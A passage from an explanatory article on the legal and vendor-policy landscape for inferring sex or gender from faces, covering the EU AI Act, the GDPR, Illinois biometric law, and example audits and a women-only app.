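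By then the company had stopped using the system. It deleted the embeddings and recordings, except those it had to keep for legal reasons, and trained its staff. The commissioners closed the case as resolved, although the company still disputed their findings and refused to promise that it would ask for opt-in consent if it resumed using the system.

Both ViaQuatro and Cadillac Fairview wanted only group statistics, as an auditor does, but were still found to have broken the law because of how they obtained the faces. An auditor who reports only totals could therefore still break the law, particularly if the photographs come from people who never agreed to any analysis. The Canadian case also points to a risk with suppliers, which may keep the embeddings even if the auditor deletes its own labels.

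### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer

Three large vendors have taken different positions on selling gender labels.

In February 2020 Google removed labels such as "man" and "woman" from its Cloud Vision service, which now tags people in images as "person". Google told developers that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance, and cited its principle of avoiding unfair bias. But the policy applied only to Cloud Vision, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash still labelled people's gender in Elobaid's tests.

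Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would stop inferring gender and emotion in its Azure Face service. New customers were denied access to these features at once, and existing customers lost it a year later. Microsoft also restricted several other attributes, including age, make-up and smiling, to customers with an approved use. It said that such labels could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services.

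Amazon kept a binary gender label in its Rekognition service but published guidance on its use. The guidance describes the label as a prediction based on physical appearance in a particular image, not an indication of the person's gender identity. Amazon advises against using the label for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services, and recommends it for aggregate statistics, such as the share of women among a platform's users. This advice is compatible with using the label in an audit, but not in a selfie check that decides who may join an app.

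Amazon relies on customers to follow its advice, whereas removing the label prevents useful applications as well as harmful ones. Neither approach does much to stop a determined company, which can download FairFace or DeepFace, or use CLIP to choose between two captions. Vendors can also change their policies, so developers should check the current documentation before relying on them.

### The EU AI Act

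The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on biometric data such as facial images. An explanatory recital in the Act's introduction lists sex as one such category. A face-based sex classifier therefore falls within the definition, unless it is a minor and technically necessary part of another commercial service.

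Article 5 has banned some biometric categorisation since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that sort individuals to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex is not on the list, and "sex life" does not mean the same thing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a similar but not identical list of "special categories" of personal data:

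| Attribute | Named in the AI Act's ban | Named as a special category in the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | No | No |
| Gender identity | No | No |
| Age | No | No |
| Race | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Religious beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| Health | No | Yes |

The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission cites equal representation of demographic groups in a dataset as a reason for such labelling. The exception matters to auditors who want to compare a model's accuracy by race as well as by sex.

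A system that the ban does not cover may still be high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes". Sex seems to be such an attribute, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids sex discrimination. However, recital 54 describes the same class more narrowly, as categorisation by attributes protected under Article 9 of the GDPR, which do not include sex. A recital cannot override the Act's operative text, but courts use recitals to interpret it. A cautious vendor would treat a sex classifier as high-risk, which means managing its risks, checking its training data, documenting its accuracy and allowing for human oversight.

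The original 2024 text applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for this class. The binding date depends on the amendment as finally adopted, which the EU publishes in its Official Journal, so the date in the 2024 text may be out of date.

Article 50 separately requires anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it, except in some law enforcement. This duty applies from 2 August 2026 whether or not the system is high-risk, and the Commission did not propose to delay it. Screens like those in São Paulo would need a notice in Europe. It is less clear how the duty applies to stored test photographs, whose subjects may be impossible to contact.

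Article 10(5) of the Act's 2024 text also lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data ("special categories" of data) where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Digital Omnibus proposal would extend this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

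An auditor needs a legal basis of this kind to infer race, but not to infer sex alone, because sex is not a special category. A smile detector is unlikely to be high-risk, so under the 2024 text its maker probably could not rely on Article 10(5) to audit it by race.

### When the GDPR treats an inferred attribute as sensitive

The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, including photographs and inferred labels. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

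Biometric data belong to these categories only when an organisation processes them to identify someone uniquely. The 2020 guidelines on video devices from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, describe a shop owner who uses cameras to adapt advertisements to customers' gender and age. This example closely resembles the Canadian case. If the system only classifies people and creates no templates to identify them, Article 9 does not apply, though the owner still needs a lawful basis and must inform customers. A system that stores embeddings capable of identifying people, as Cadillac Fairview's supplier did, would be harder to defend.

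Other data can fall under Article 9 if they allow sensitive information to be inferred. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, and that Article 9 covers such indirect disclosure. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that the article's prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. By that reasoning, a classifier that labels a straight man as gay still produces sensitive data about him.

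A label of "woman" does not normally reveal any of the GDPR's special categories of data, but it could if a company used it to work out who is transgender. The GDPR does not list transgender status as a special category, and whether it counts as one is unsettled. Information about a person's medical transition is health data, which is a special category.

Ordinary data about sex still have to be necessary and accurate. In January 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the French railway company SNCF did not need to know whether customers were "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell them tickets, and could address them in neutral terms. In March 2025 it ruled that a transgender man could have his gender corrected in Hungary's asylum register, and that the authorities could not demand proof of surgery. A company that stores inferred sex could face similar requests for correction from people its classifier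 has mislabelled.

### Biometric privacy in Illinois

The United States has no general federal law on biometric privacy. The best-known state law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a private company collects a "scan of hand or face geometry", it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

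The law excludes photographs and demographic data from its definition of a biometric identifier, so it does not cover a selfie or the label "woman" in itself, but it may cover the face scan that produces the label. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Zellmer v. Meta* that numerical face data fall outside the law if they cannot identify anyone. A company whose classifier outputs only a sex and immediately discards the embedding therefore has a better defence than one that stores embeddings from a face recognition model.

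People can sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself. The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, each person can generally recover only once for repeated collection by the same method. A company that unlawfully scanned 10,000 people in Illinois could owe $10 million for negligence alone.

### The smile-detector audit

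The EU AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation does not stop the company in the running example from labelling its test photographs by sex, because sex is not one of the attributes the ban lists. The detector is probably not an emotion recognition system under the Act. The Act excludes software that merely detects an obvious expression such as a smile, unless someone uses the result to infer what the person feels.

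The company still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR for analysing the photographs. It could argue that it has a legitimate interest in checking its product for bias. That argument is stronger if the company obtained the photographs lawfully, cannot reasonably ask people their sex, and uses the labels for nothing else. If its classifier counts as high-risk, most of the technical duties fall on the vendor, but the company also has duties, such as following the vendor's instructions and overseeing the system's use.

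Adding race to the audit would make the company's legal position much harder. If the company checks inferred labels against people's stated gender, keeping a table of who was mislabelled would also make it much harder, because the table could help someone guess who is transgender. The company should delete the table as soon as it has calculated the error rates.

In Illinois, the main question is whether the classifier scans face geometry in a way that could identify people. If it does, the company needs written releases from the Illinois residents in its test set, even though it will publish only totals. Using photographs of people who agreed to this kind of research would avoid most of the risk.

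### A women-only app

An app that refuses people because of their inferred sex is subject to the same privacy rules and to discrimination law. The EU's AI Act does not ban the selfie check, but the company has to tell applicants about it and may have to treat the classifier as high-risk. Under the GDPR, the company would have to explain why it needs to analyse faces when it could ask applicants their gender. It could reasonably answer that some men would lie, but the check would also have to work well enough to justify refusing thousands of women. If refusal significantly affected applicants, the GDPR would also limit decisions made by software alone and generally entitle applicants to human review.

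EU law allows providers to offer a service only or mainly to one sex if they have a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The Court of Justice has also treated discrimination against people who have undergone gender reassignment as sex discrimination, at least in employment. A women-only app could therefore be lawful in principle, but its operator could still lose a case over how it determines who is a woman.

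In Australia, the Tickle ruling makes it unlawful to exclude a transgender woman because of her appearance in a selfie, unless an exemption applies. In Britain, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in *For Women Scotland* (2025) that "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex, although the Act separately prohibits discrimination because of gender reassignment. An app entitled to select by biological sex would still have a practical problem, because its classifier measures appearance.

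A less risky design would use the classifier only to speed up admission. The app would accept applicants whom the classifier labels as women and offer everyone else another route, such as stating their gender or talking to staff. In the example of a million applicants, 19,000 women would then face a delay instead of a refusal. More men might get in by lying, so the app would also need to act on how members behave.
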